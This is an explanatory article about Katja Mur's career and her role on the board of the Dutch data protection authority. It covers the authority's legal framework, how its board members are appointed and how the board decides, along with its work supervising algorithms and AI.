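# Katja Mur: career and role on the board of the Dutch data protection authority

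## What is the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, and how are its board members appointed?

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority, is an independent public body that checks whether companies and government bodies handle personal data lawfully. Its board consists of a chair and two other members, who make its decisions together. Katja Mur has sat on the board alongside Aleid Wolfsen and Monique Verdier. Her name appears under the authority's agenda for 2020–2023 and its annual reports for 2020, 2021 and 2022.

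Most of the AP's work rests on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), the European Union's general law on personal data. It sets rules for organisations that collect or use information about identifiable people, gives those people rights over that information, and requires every member state to have a supervisory authority. It entered into force in 2016 and has applied since 25 May 2018. EU regulations bind directly, without a national law to convert them, but the GDPR leaves some matters to each country, including the make-up of its authority. The Netherlands arranged these in the *General Data Protection Regulation Implementation Act* (2018), abbreviated in Dutch as UAVG. All but one of the act's articles also took effect on 25 May 2018, according to the commencement decree in the Staatsblad (2018), the Dutch official gazette.

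The AI Act is a separate EU regulation that sets duties for those who make or use AI systems according to the risks the systems pose. It came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The AP has coordinated Dutch supervision of algorithms and AI since 2023, before the act came into force.

### Tasks and powers

Some of the AP's work comes from public complaints and tips about possible GDPR violations. Van Trigt (2026) reports in *Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens ontvangt veel klachten over camera's* that there were more than 13,500 of these in 2025, 75 per cent more than the year before. The AP also investigates both the state and businesses. In November 2026 it concluded that the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax authority, fell short on ten of the twelve points it had checked, with problems including security, algorithms and discrimination (Nieuws.nl, *Belastingdienst schendt privacyregels,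 oordeelt AP*, 2026).

One of the AP's less visible tasks is advising on draft laws. The Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting* (2022), the government's explanatory memorandum to a bill amending the Implementation Act, describes two responses to such advice. The AP objected to a proposed general clause on the use of sensitive data in reports to the police, which it thought unnecessary, and the government dropped the clause. The AP also wanted to scrap or drastically improve article 41 of the act, which lets organisations set aside people's data rights under certain conditions. The government declined because it could not yet assess the consequences.

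The AP's officials and board members may enter a home without the resident's permission only if the AP has given them explicit, special authorisation. The AP can impose enforcement orders to make offenders comply, and it can fine them, including public bodies. The maximum fine for unlawfully using data about criminal convictions is €20 million or, for a company, 4 per cent of worldwide annual sales if that is more. The AP's largest fine so far was €290 million, imposed on Uber in 2024 for unlawfully transferring drivers' data to the United States, according to DutchNews.nl's *Big tech lawyer to chair Dutch privacy watchdog AP*. It also fined the company behind the taxi app Yango €100 million for storing data on Russian servers.

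The Implementation Act does not cover data processing under the law on the intelligence and security services. The defence minister can also exempt certain deployments of the armed forces, provided the AP is told of the decision as quickly as possible.

### Independence from the government

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens investigates government bodies such as the tax service, so it has to be independent of the cabinet. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the independence of data protection authorities, as the EU's agency for fundamental rights pointed out in a study of their work (FRA, 2024). Under Article 52 of the GDPR, members of an authority must stay free from direct or indirect outside influence and must "neither seek nor take instructions from anybody". During their term they may not take up any incompatible occupation, paid or unpaid. The authority must also have its own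 staff, under the sole direction of its members, and a separate public budget (CNPD, *Independent supervisory authorities*).

The AP is a public body that carries out a state task outside the hierarchy of a ministry. A general framework act gives Dutch ministers certain powers over such bodies, but the Implementation Act removes several of them for the AP. The minister cannot lay down policy rules for it or annul its decisions, and can intervene for neglect of duty only in financial management and administrative organisation. The AP may also refuse to give the minister information that it received from third parties in confidence. The chair, not the minister, disciplines the other board members, and the president of The Hague Court of Appeal disciplines the chair, under an adapted version of the rules for judges.

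The minister still has some influence over the AP. One reason is what Dutch administrative law calls system responsibility. According to a letter published by the Staten-Generaal (2025), the Dutch parliament, a minister follows how a part of the public sector works and steps in when the system itself needs changing, for example by proposing a new law. The minister also decides how much the AP gets from the national budget, although the AP drafts its own. *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht* (Monterie, 2026) reports from the government's budget papers that the AP gets €56.8 million for 2027, €3.1 million less than in 2026. No rule on independence prevents such a cut, which can limit how many cases the authority takes up without anyone giving it an instruction.

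### From nomination to royal decree

The minister also nominates the board members. The GDPR lets each country choose whether parliament, the government, the head of state or an independent body appoints the members of its authority, as long as the procedure is transparent. The Dutch procedure, set out in article 7 of the Implementation Act, does not involve parliament.

Article 7 of the Implementation Act sets the size of the board at a chair and two other members. Earlier texts allowed a smaller board. The board rules of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2016), from the time of the previous privacy law, provided for a chair and "at most" two others, as did the original bill for the Implementation Act that the government sent to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

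The responsible minister, named in the act as the minister for legal protection (a post within the justice ministry), nominates a candidate for the board. The candidate is then appointed by royal decree, a formal government decision that the king and a minister sign. Under a separate decree on the members' legal position in the Staatsblad (2019), members receive a copy of the royal decree on appointment and on reappointment. The chair and the two other members also receive written notice of their place of work, salary and working hours. The royal decree is therefore the document to check for when a particular member's term began.

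The chair and the ordinary members serve five-year terms, and each may serve one further term. Older pages about the AP sometimes give four years for ordinary members, a figure from the previous law, the *Wet bescherming persoonsgegevens* (2000), which lapsed when the Implementation Act took effect. The four-year term in Article 7 applies to the Advisory Council, a group from various sectors of society that advises the AP on general questions of data protection. The minister appoints the council's members on the chair's nomination for up to four years at a time and can reappoint them twice.

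The law also allows for extraordinary members, who should reflect a cross-section of society. They do not fill any of the three regular seats, but they are nominated and appointed by royal decree in the same way and for the same term as regular members. Any member can leave early, since the minister must grant a discharge on request.

### Qualifications and the 2026 amendment

For years the Implementation Act set a professional requirement for the chair, who must be eligible for appointment as a judge, but none for the other two members. This was an awkward gap, because article 54 of the GDPR requires member states to set out in law the qualifications members need and the procedure for appointing them.

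An amending act of 10 June 2026, published as the Staatsblad's *Verzamelwet gegevensbescherming* (2026), addresses the gap by adding a new fifth paragraph to article 7. Under that paragraph, a ministerial regulation, which a minister adopts without a vote in parliament, must set the conditions and qualifications for membership and the appointment procedure. The old paragraphs five to nine become six to ten, so the five-year term is now in paragraph six and the limit on reappointment in paragraph seven, both unchanged in substance.

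The act does not list qualifications for board members. In the explanatory memorandum to the Tweede Kamer, the government mentioned relevant experience, education or background as possible requirements and, for a member who would look after the AP's internal operations, experience in that field. It also envisaged a description of how a vacancy arises, how selection works before the nomination, and who takes part at each stage. A trade body for the digital sector and an association of IT lawyers had already proposed requirements during the consultation, but the government deferred these until the drafting of the regulation.

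The government argued that a minister's regulation satisfies the duty to settle the matter "by law". The GDPR uses "law" in a broad sense, and its recital 41 allows rules that no parliament has voted on, provided they are clear, precise and foreseeable in their application. The government's reading seems fair, but it means that compliance depends on what the regulation contains.

The Staatsblad's *Besluit van 9 juli 2026 tot vaststelling van het tijdstip van inwerkingtreding* (2026) brought the amending act, including the new paragraph, into force on 1 September 2026, except for a clause about accountants. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2026) has since relied on another part of the act, a new duty to publish its sanction decisions, when changing its publication policy. The law obliges the minister to set requirements for ordinary members by ministerial regulation, but searches up to early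 December 2026 found no such regulation. Until one appears, candidates have no published list of requirements to measure themselves against. The amendment cannot have governed Mur's first appointment, since she was on the board years before it took effect.

### The chairs since 2016

Aleid Wolfsen chaired the authority for ten years from 2016. Geert Potjewijd succeeded him on 1 August 2026, a month before the amendment took effect. DutchNews.nl reported that the cabinet approved Potjewijd's appointment on the recommendation of Claudia van Bruggen, the state secretary for justice and security. His five-year term can be renewed once.

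Potjewijd came from the law firm De Brauw Blackstone Westbroek, where he had worked for 27 years and co-headed the data protection and cybersecurity practice. He had defended companies against the kind of claims and enforcement that the AP deals with, and his clients included TikTok, Oracle, Salesforce and Uber, which received the AP's record fine. The board's rules on impartiality therefore have some practical importance.

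### How the board decides

Those rules are part of the board regulations that the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) adopted on 23 September 2025. A member who thinks their impartiality in a matter could be questioned can ask to withdraw from it. The AP can also exclude a member who has not asked to withdraw, and the appearance of bias may be reason enough. A member who withdraws takes no part in the discussion or decision.

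In principle, the board meets once a week behind closed doors. The chair, the other members, the secretary and invited guests attend, unless the chair or a member wants a meeting of the board alone. Extraordinary members may join the discussion but have no vote. Directors, the senior managers below the board, prepare the proposals and advice for the meeting or are responsible for their preparation. They then make sure the organisation carries out the board's decisions and report back periodically.

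The members aim for unanimity. If they cannot agree, they postpone the matter for a week, unless it is urgent, and then decide by majority. However, a member can hold the portfolio for a theme, meaning first responsibility for that subject, and the board cannot decide on a theme without its portfolio holder's consent. On a full board, two members can therefore outvote the third on most matters, but not on the third member's own theme. If circumstances leave only two members at the meeting and they disagree, the chair has the casting vote. It is not entirely clear from the wording whether that vote also overrides a portfolio holder, though the consent rule contains no exceptions.

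This arrangement may not have applied in earlier years. The Implementation Act has let members divide their duties among themselves since 2018, but the clause on portfolio holders is new. The corresponding article in the previous board rules, published in June 2025, had no such clause (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025).

Because the meetings are closed, outsiders see little of how individual members voted. A member who disagrees with a decision can have a note explaining why entered in the minutes, which go to the members. The AP must, however, publish on its website how the chair and other members divide their tasks, which member holds which portfolio, and what outside positions they hold.

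## What did Katja Mur do before the AP, and how did she join its board?

Searches up to early December 2026 found no biography of Katja Mur that gives her education or the posts she held before the AP. The only clue is her title in the 2020 annual report of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, which she signed as "drs. C.E. Mur". "Drs." stands for *doctorandus*, an older Dutch title for university graduates at roughly master's level. Law graduates normally use "mr." and engineers "ir.", as Wolfsen and Verdier do in the same report, so Mur's degree is probably in another field, though people with two degrees do not always use both titles.

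The law set no professional requirement for ordinary board members when Mur joined, so her seat does not indicate her background.

### The dispute over the third seat

Van Dam, an MP for the Christian Democrats (CDA), introduced an amendment to the Implementation Act that made the third seat on the board compulsory.

On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, the business newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* reported that staff were leaving the AP and that its leadership faced criticism. A few days later, Van Dam raised the article with Sander Dekker, the minister for legal protection, during question time (*Vragenuur*) in the Tweede Kamer. He asked whether the AP was short of staff, what Dekker would do about the complaints about the chair, and what had happened to the third seat.

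Dekker thought the article was too gloomy. He said eleven people had left since May 2017, but 54 had arrived and ten more were about to start. He accepted that the AP lost experience when people left. The AP was planning a survey of how outsiders saw its work, but Van Dam wanted it to fix its internal problems first, and he thought a broader leadership would help.

MPs from two other parties also backed the third seat. Koopmans of the liberal VVD, who said he had co-signed Van Dam's proposal, wanted the seat to go to someone with practical experience. The chair, Wolfsen, had been a judge, an MP and the mayor of Utrecht, according to the Eerste Kamer's short biography, *Mr. A. Wolfsen*. Koopmans's preference did not bind those making the selection, so it is not evidence of Mur's earlier career.

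Van Dam also asked whether the minister or the chair controlled the appointment. Dekker replied that the AP would recruit and select the candidate with the Algemene Bestuursdienst (ABD), which helps fill senior posts in the Dutch civil service. The proposal would then come to him for the formal decision. He expected recruitment to start very soon.

This did not satisfy Van Dam, who worried that the choice lay largely with the AP itself. His concern was reasonable, since the AP would be helping to choose a member of its own board while its chair was under criticism. But a selection run by the minister would also have been a problem, because the AP supervises the government. The act did not specify the steps before the nomination, so Dekker's answer usefully shows how the AP and the ministry intended to fill the seat.

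### Two new members in February 2019

The board was complete again from February 2019, when two new members joined. Dekker reported this to parliament on 11 June 2019 in *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (Minister voor Rechtsbescherming, 2019), a letter mainly about the AP's workload and budget. Wolfsen had been chair since 2016, so the new members must have taken the two ordinary seats. Van Dam's amendment accounts for one of the vacancies. The letter does not explain the other, although it mentions various personnel changes at the AP during 2018.

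Dekker did not name the new members, but Mur was very probably one of them. She and Verdier held the two ordinary seats by 13 April 2021, when the board signed the annual report for 2020. If Mur had joined after February 2019, one of the two newcomers would have had to leave within about two years. Her name also appears under the AP's agenda for 2020–2023, which suggests that she joined early if the board signed it around the start of that period.

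The two members joined an authority that was changing quickly. During 2018 it had reorganised and grown from 109 to 157 full-time posts, and on 1 January 2019 it became a separate legal entity. It had concentrated on explaining the new rules in 2018, and opened only 17 formal enforcement procedures in response to more than 11,000 complaints. For 2019 it planned to focus more on enforcement and penalties.

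MPs had also disputed the AP's funding at question time. Van Nispen of the Socialist Party doubted that 120 people could supervise companies the size of Facebook, and Buitenweg of GroenLinks, the green party, said the budget was below the minimum that a study had found necessary. Dekker wanted to wait about a year before judging. In his June 2019 letter he added €3.4 million, bringing the AP's annual budget to €18.5 million.

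### Her terms on the board

The searches did not find a royal decree appointing or reappointing Mur, or her exact starting date, so her terms have to be inferred from the statutory five-year term, renewable once, which had replaced the older four-year term by February 2019.

Counting from February 2019, her first term would have ended in February 2024 and a second would end in February 2029, though the dates in the decrees could differ slightly.

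The AP's annual accounts, which follow the Dutch law on top officials' pay (the WNT), show that Mur served on the board throughout 2023 and 2024. She was still a member in March 2025. If she did start in February 2019, her first term would have run out by early 2024, so she must have received a second term then.

If she had joined later, in 2020 for example, her first term would have lasted into 2025, and her service in 2024 would not point to a reappointment. She must have joined by 13 April 2021, the date of the first of these annual reports with her signature. Her first term would therefore have ended by April 2026, and she would have needed a reappointment to serve beyond that month.

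## What does Katja Mur do on the board, and what is her part in supervising AI?

As a board member, Katja Mur shares responsibility for all of the AP's work, including its supervision of algorithms and AI. Searches up to early December 2026 found no evidence that she holds a portfolio for AI or any other subject. A portfolio would give her a veto on that subject.

### Duties she shares with the other members

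According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' annual report for 2024 (*Jaarverslag 2024*, 2025), all three board members are involved in supervision, enforcement, complaints, public information, advice on legislation and internal operations. Under the board rules the authority adopted in September 2025, the chair has the general lead but directs the staff together with the other members.

At the end of 2024 the AP had the equivalent of 320 full-time staff in six directorates, counting temporary and seconded workers, up from 252 a year earlier. Its three board members cannot personally take every decision in an organisation of that size. In a decision of 14 May 2024, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) authorised officials in its secretariat to act on its behalf, so Mur may not have seen every letter or decision sent in its name.

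Some internal matters do go to the board. In 2024 the AP's data protection officer, who checks how the AP itself handles personal data, reported to the board or some of its members eight times. The board also discussed regular budget reports, and the AP organised training for the board and directors on NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive.

The 2024 annual report mentions two more specific roles without naming who held them. The AP appointed a special portfolio holder for Big Tech that year to improve coordination on large technology companies. A board member also acted as the most senior manager under the integrity policy and met regularly with the integrity officer, the confidential advisers and the head of human resources. Mur may have held either role, but so may Wolfsen or Verdier. The Big Tech portfolio holder may not have been a board member, since the clause on board members' portfolios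 dates only from September 2025.

### Statements in her own name

The searches found one public statement by Mur, an interview with Waag, an Amsterdam institute that works on technology and society. She discussed the online profiling of children, ways to counter it and the political significance of personal data. Waag's short English notice lists these topics but not her arguments.

The interview followed the publication of the Code for Children's Rights, a set of principles for designers of digital services that Waag drew up with Leiden University. Waag also linked the interview to the arrival of a new Dutch government. The notice is undated, but the code came out in 2021 and the next government took office in January 2022, so the interview probably took place around then. Waag's founder and director, Marleen Stikker, was on the AP's Advisory Council by the end of 2024, though she may have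 joined after the interview.

Profiling often relies on algorithms, so it is closely related to AI. But the searches found nothing by Mur on AI chatbots or on how the AP should supervise algorithms. When the AP warned in October 2025 about voting advice from chatbots, it quoted its vice-chair, Monique Verdier.

### What the board signed on algorithms and AI

Mur signed several documents about the AP's plans for AI with Wolfsen and Verdier. The documents are good evidence of what the board agreed on, but they don't indicate who proposed or wrote which part.

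The most detailed document is the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Focus AP 2020-2023*, a four-year agenda. Mur's name comes first under the foreword only because the names are in alphabetical order. The board chose to give extra attention to the trade in personal data, digital government, and AI and algorithms. It put profiling, the topic of Mur's interview, mainly under the trade in data.

The board saw advantages in algorithms, such as a quick decision on a mortgage or an insurance policy, but it also listed several risks. Organisations could be using incorrect or unlawfully obtained data, and the results could give a distorted picture of reality. People could not always find out how a system had reached a decision about them, and sometimes the AP could not either. The board wanted to look out for groups who knew little about these systems but felt their effects more than others did.

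The AP planned to build a system of supervision with partners in the Netherlands and abroad, emphasising whether organisations could explain their automated decisions. For example, if a company refused someone a service, that person should be able to learn how the process worked, what the main factors were and how they led to the outcome. The legal basis was the GDPR, which has general principles of lawfulness, fairness and transparency as well as specific articles on profiling and automated decisions. It let the AP act years before the AI Act, but only where a system used personal data.

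The forewords to the annual reports are shorter and deal mostly with money and staff. In the foreword for 2020, the board of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cited independent research finding that the authority needed to grow from 184 to 470 full-time posts to do its legal tasks properly. At the time, people with a complaint about an organisation had to wait half a year.

In the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Jaarverslag 2022* (2023), Mur and her two colleagues announced that 2023 would be, among other things, the year of algorithm supervision. They said they preferred to step in before something went wrong, for instance before an algorithm built on prejudice affected someone. They also asked for considerably more money and staff.

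Two years later they wrote that the AP still had too little capacity for public information and supervision on algorithms and AI. The AP had 320 staff at the end of 2024, far below the 470 in the earlier research, which predated the AP's new tasks on algorithms.

### The algorithm coordination department

Those new tasks came from the government's coalition agreement. Since January 2023 the AP has had coordinating, signalling and supporting tasks in the supervision of algorithms, on top of its normal work on personal data. The state secretary for the interior listed these tasks, which did not include enforcement, in a letter to parliament, the *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2023).

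According to Privacy Company's advisory report *Scenario’s algoritmetoezicht* (2022), the AP received separate money for the work: €1 million in 2023, €2 million in 2024, €3 million in 2025 and €3.6 million a year from 2026. The money did not cover the AP's existing supervision of government algorithms that process personal data, or the authority that the Netherlands would later have to designate under the AI Act.

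The AP placed the new tasks in its algorithm coordination department (Directie Coördinatie Algoritmes, DCA). The department started in 2023 and became a separate directorate on 1 April 2024. It looks for risks that cut across sectors, strengthens cooperation between supervisors, and contributes to policy and guidance.

The department publishes its findings in a periodic report on AI and algorithm risks in the Netherlands. In 2024 it looked at how well government bodies keep their algorithms under democratic control and recommended improvements. It also stressed the value of random samples in detecting discrimination. An agency that checks only the people its algorithm selects cannot tell whether everyone else breaks the rules just as often. A random sample gives the agency a comparison group.

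Dutch digital supervisors cooperate partly through an algorithm and AI chamber, where they met seven times in 2024. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) has a coordinating role where other supervisors also have responsibilities, as it explained to the Eerste Kamer, the upper house of parliament, in *Democratische beheersing van algoritmes en AI* (2025). It pays particular attention to non-discrimination, arbitrary treatment and transparency.

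The AP normally uses the GDPR to act against particular algorithms. In 2024 it concluded that DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, had used a discriminatory and therefore unlawful algorithm to look for abuse of grants for students living away from home. DUO had no sound justification for its criteria. The education minister took steps to compensate for the harm, partly in response to the AP's interim findings.

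The AP also fined Clearview, an American company that had collected billions of photos of faces from the internet for facial recognition. The AP proposed text for a joint opinion on AI models that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in December 2024. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, but the authorities will not readily assume that a model is anonymous.

Cases like these may be only a small part of the problem. People often can't easily see when AI has violated their privacy, so they don't complain to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), and it has to look for violations itself. In 2024 it had almost no capacity for investigations on its own initiative. The AP has an interest in making this argument because it is asking for more money, but a parliamentary committee of inquiry had also concluded that its budget was too small.

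### The AP and the AI Act

In 2022, before the AI Act became law, the AP wrote to the responsible minister with arguments for the European negotiations. It wanted the act to protect citizens well and to complement the GDPR.

After the act came into force in August 2024, the Netherlands still had to decide which supervisors would enforce which parts. On 7 November 2024 the AP and the RDI, the government inspectorate for digital infrastructure, presented joint final advice on this to three ministries. The AP and the RDI wanted to prevent gaps between the supervisors' areas of work. The advice itself did not give either of them new powers.

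The AP also prepared for the act by joining NEN, the Dutch standards organisation, to help develop European standards for AI. With the RDI and the economic affairs ministry, it ran a pilot for a regulatory sandbox, which brings start-ups into contact with supervisors. It published three calls for input about AI uses that the act would prohibit from February 2025, to find out where organisations needed more explanation.

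The European Commission then proposed postponing parts of the act by a year to a year and a half, after delays in designating supervisors, funding them and producing the standards that organisations need. The searches did not establish which powers the AP holds under the act in late 2026, but its coordinating role does not depend on the act.

### The 2024 evaluation

While the AP was taking on these tasks, researchers from Tilburg University and the consultancy Berenschot were evaluating how it functioned. They presented their final report, *Evaluatie Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (Zouridis, Leenes and colleagues, 2024), on 31 October 2024. The AP sent it to the Tweede Kamer on 3 March 2025, with advice from the committee that oversaw the evaluation.

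The AP drew lessons from it for the whole organisation. In its 2024 annual report, the AP accepted that it had to communicate better and build closer contact with the organisations it supervises. It cited the DUO investigation as a good example, because it had shared its provisional conclusions and the minister had acted on them before the investigation ended. The AP promised to discuss the recommendations and its response in the next annual report.

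The government sent parliament its own response on 14 July 2025, in the *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2025).

The AP had also published a new supervision strategy by March 2025, in which it chose a broad role for itself. It gives priority to non-discrimination, personal autonomy, transparency of power and the security of personal data. It also aims to choose whichever intervention has the widest effect, which will often not be a fine. In 2024 it held more than 2,000 conversations to encourage compliance, mediate or explain the rules.

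When Geert Potjewijd became chair, Amnesty International and Bits of Freedom urged him in their *Welkomstbrief aan de nieuwe voorzitter van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (2026) to put more effort into enforcement. They argued that compliance with privacy law was poor and that European deregulation proposals were putting it under further pressure.

### Her position under the new chair

It is uncertain whether Mur still sits on the board under Potjewijd. The last firm evidence of her membership is the foreword to the 2024 annual report, which the AP published on 14 March 2025. The searches found no later confirmation and no announcement that she has left. They also found no list of her outside positions, although the AP has to publish these on its website.

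If Mur was on the board in October 2025, she was probably still an ordinary member, because Verdier was vice-chair. The vice-chair stands in when the chair is absent. The chair appoints the vice-chair from among the other members and records the choice in a written decision, so Potjewijd could have made a different choice after he took over as chair.

It is hard to tell from the AP's formal decisions who is on the board. Potjewijd alone signed the change to the publication policy that took effect on 1 September 2026 (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2026). Wolfsen also signed the board rules of September 2025 alone, so the absence of Mur's name from the 2026 decision is no sign that she has left.
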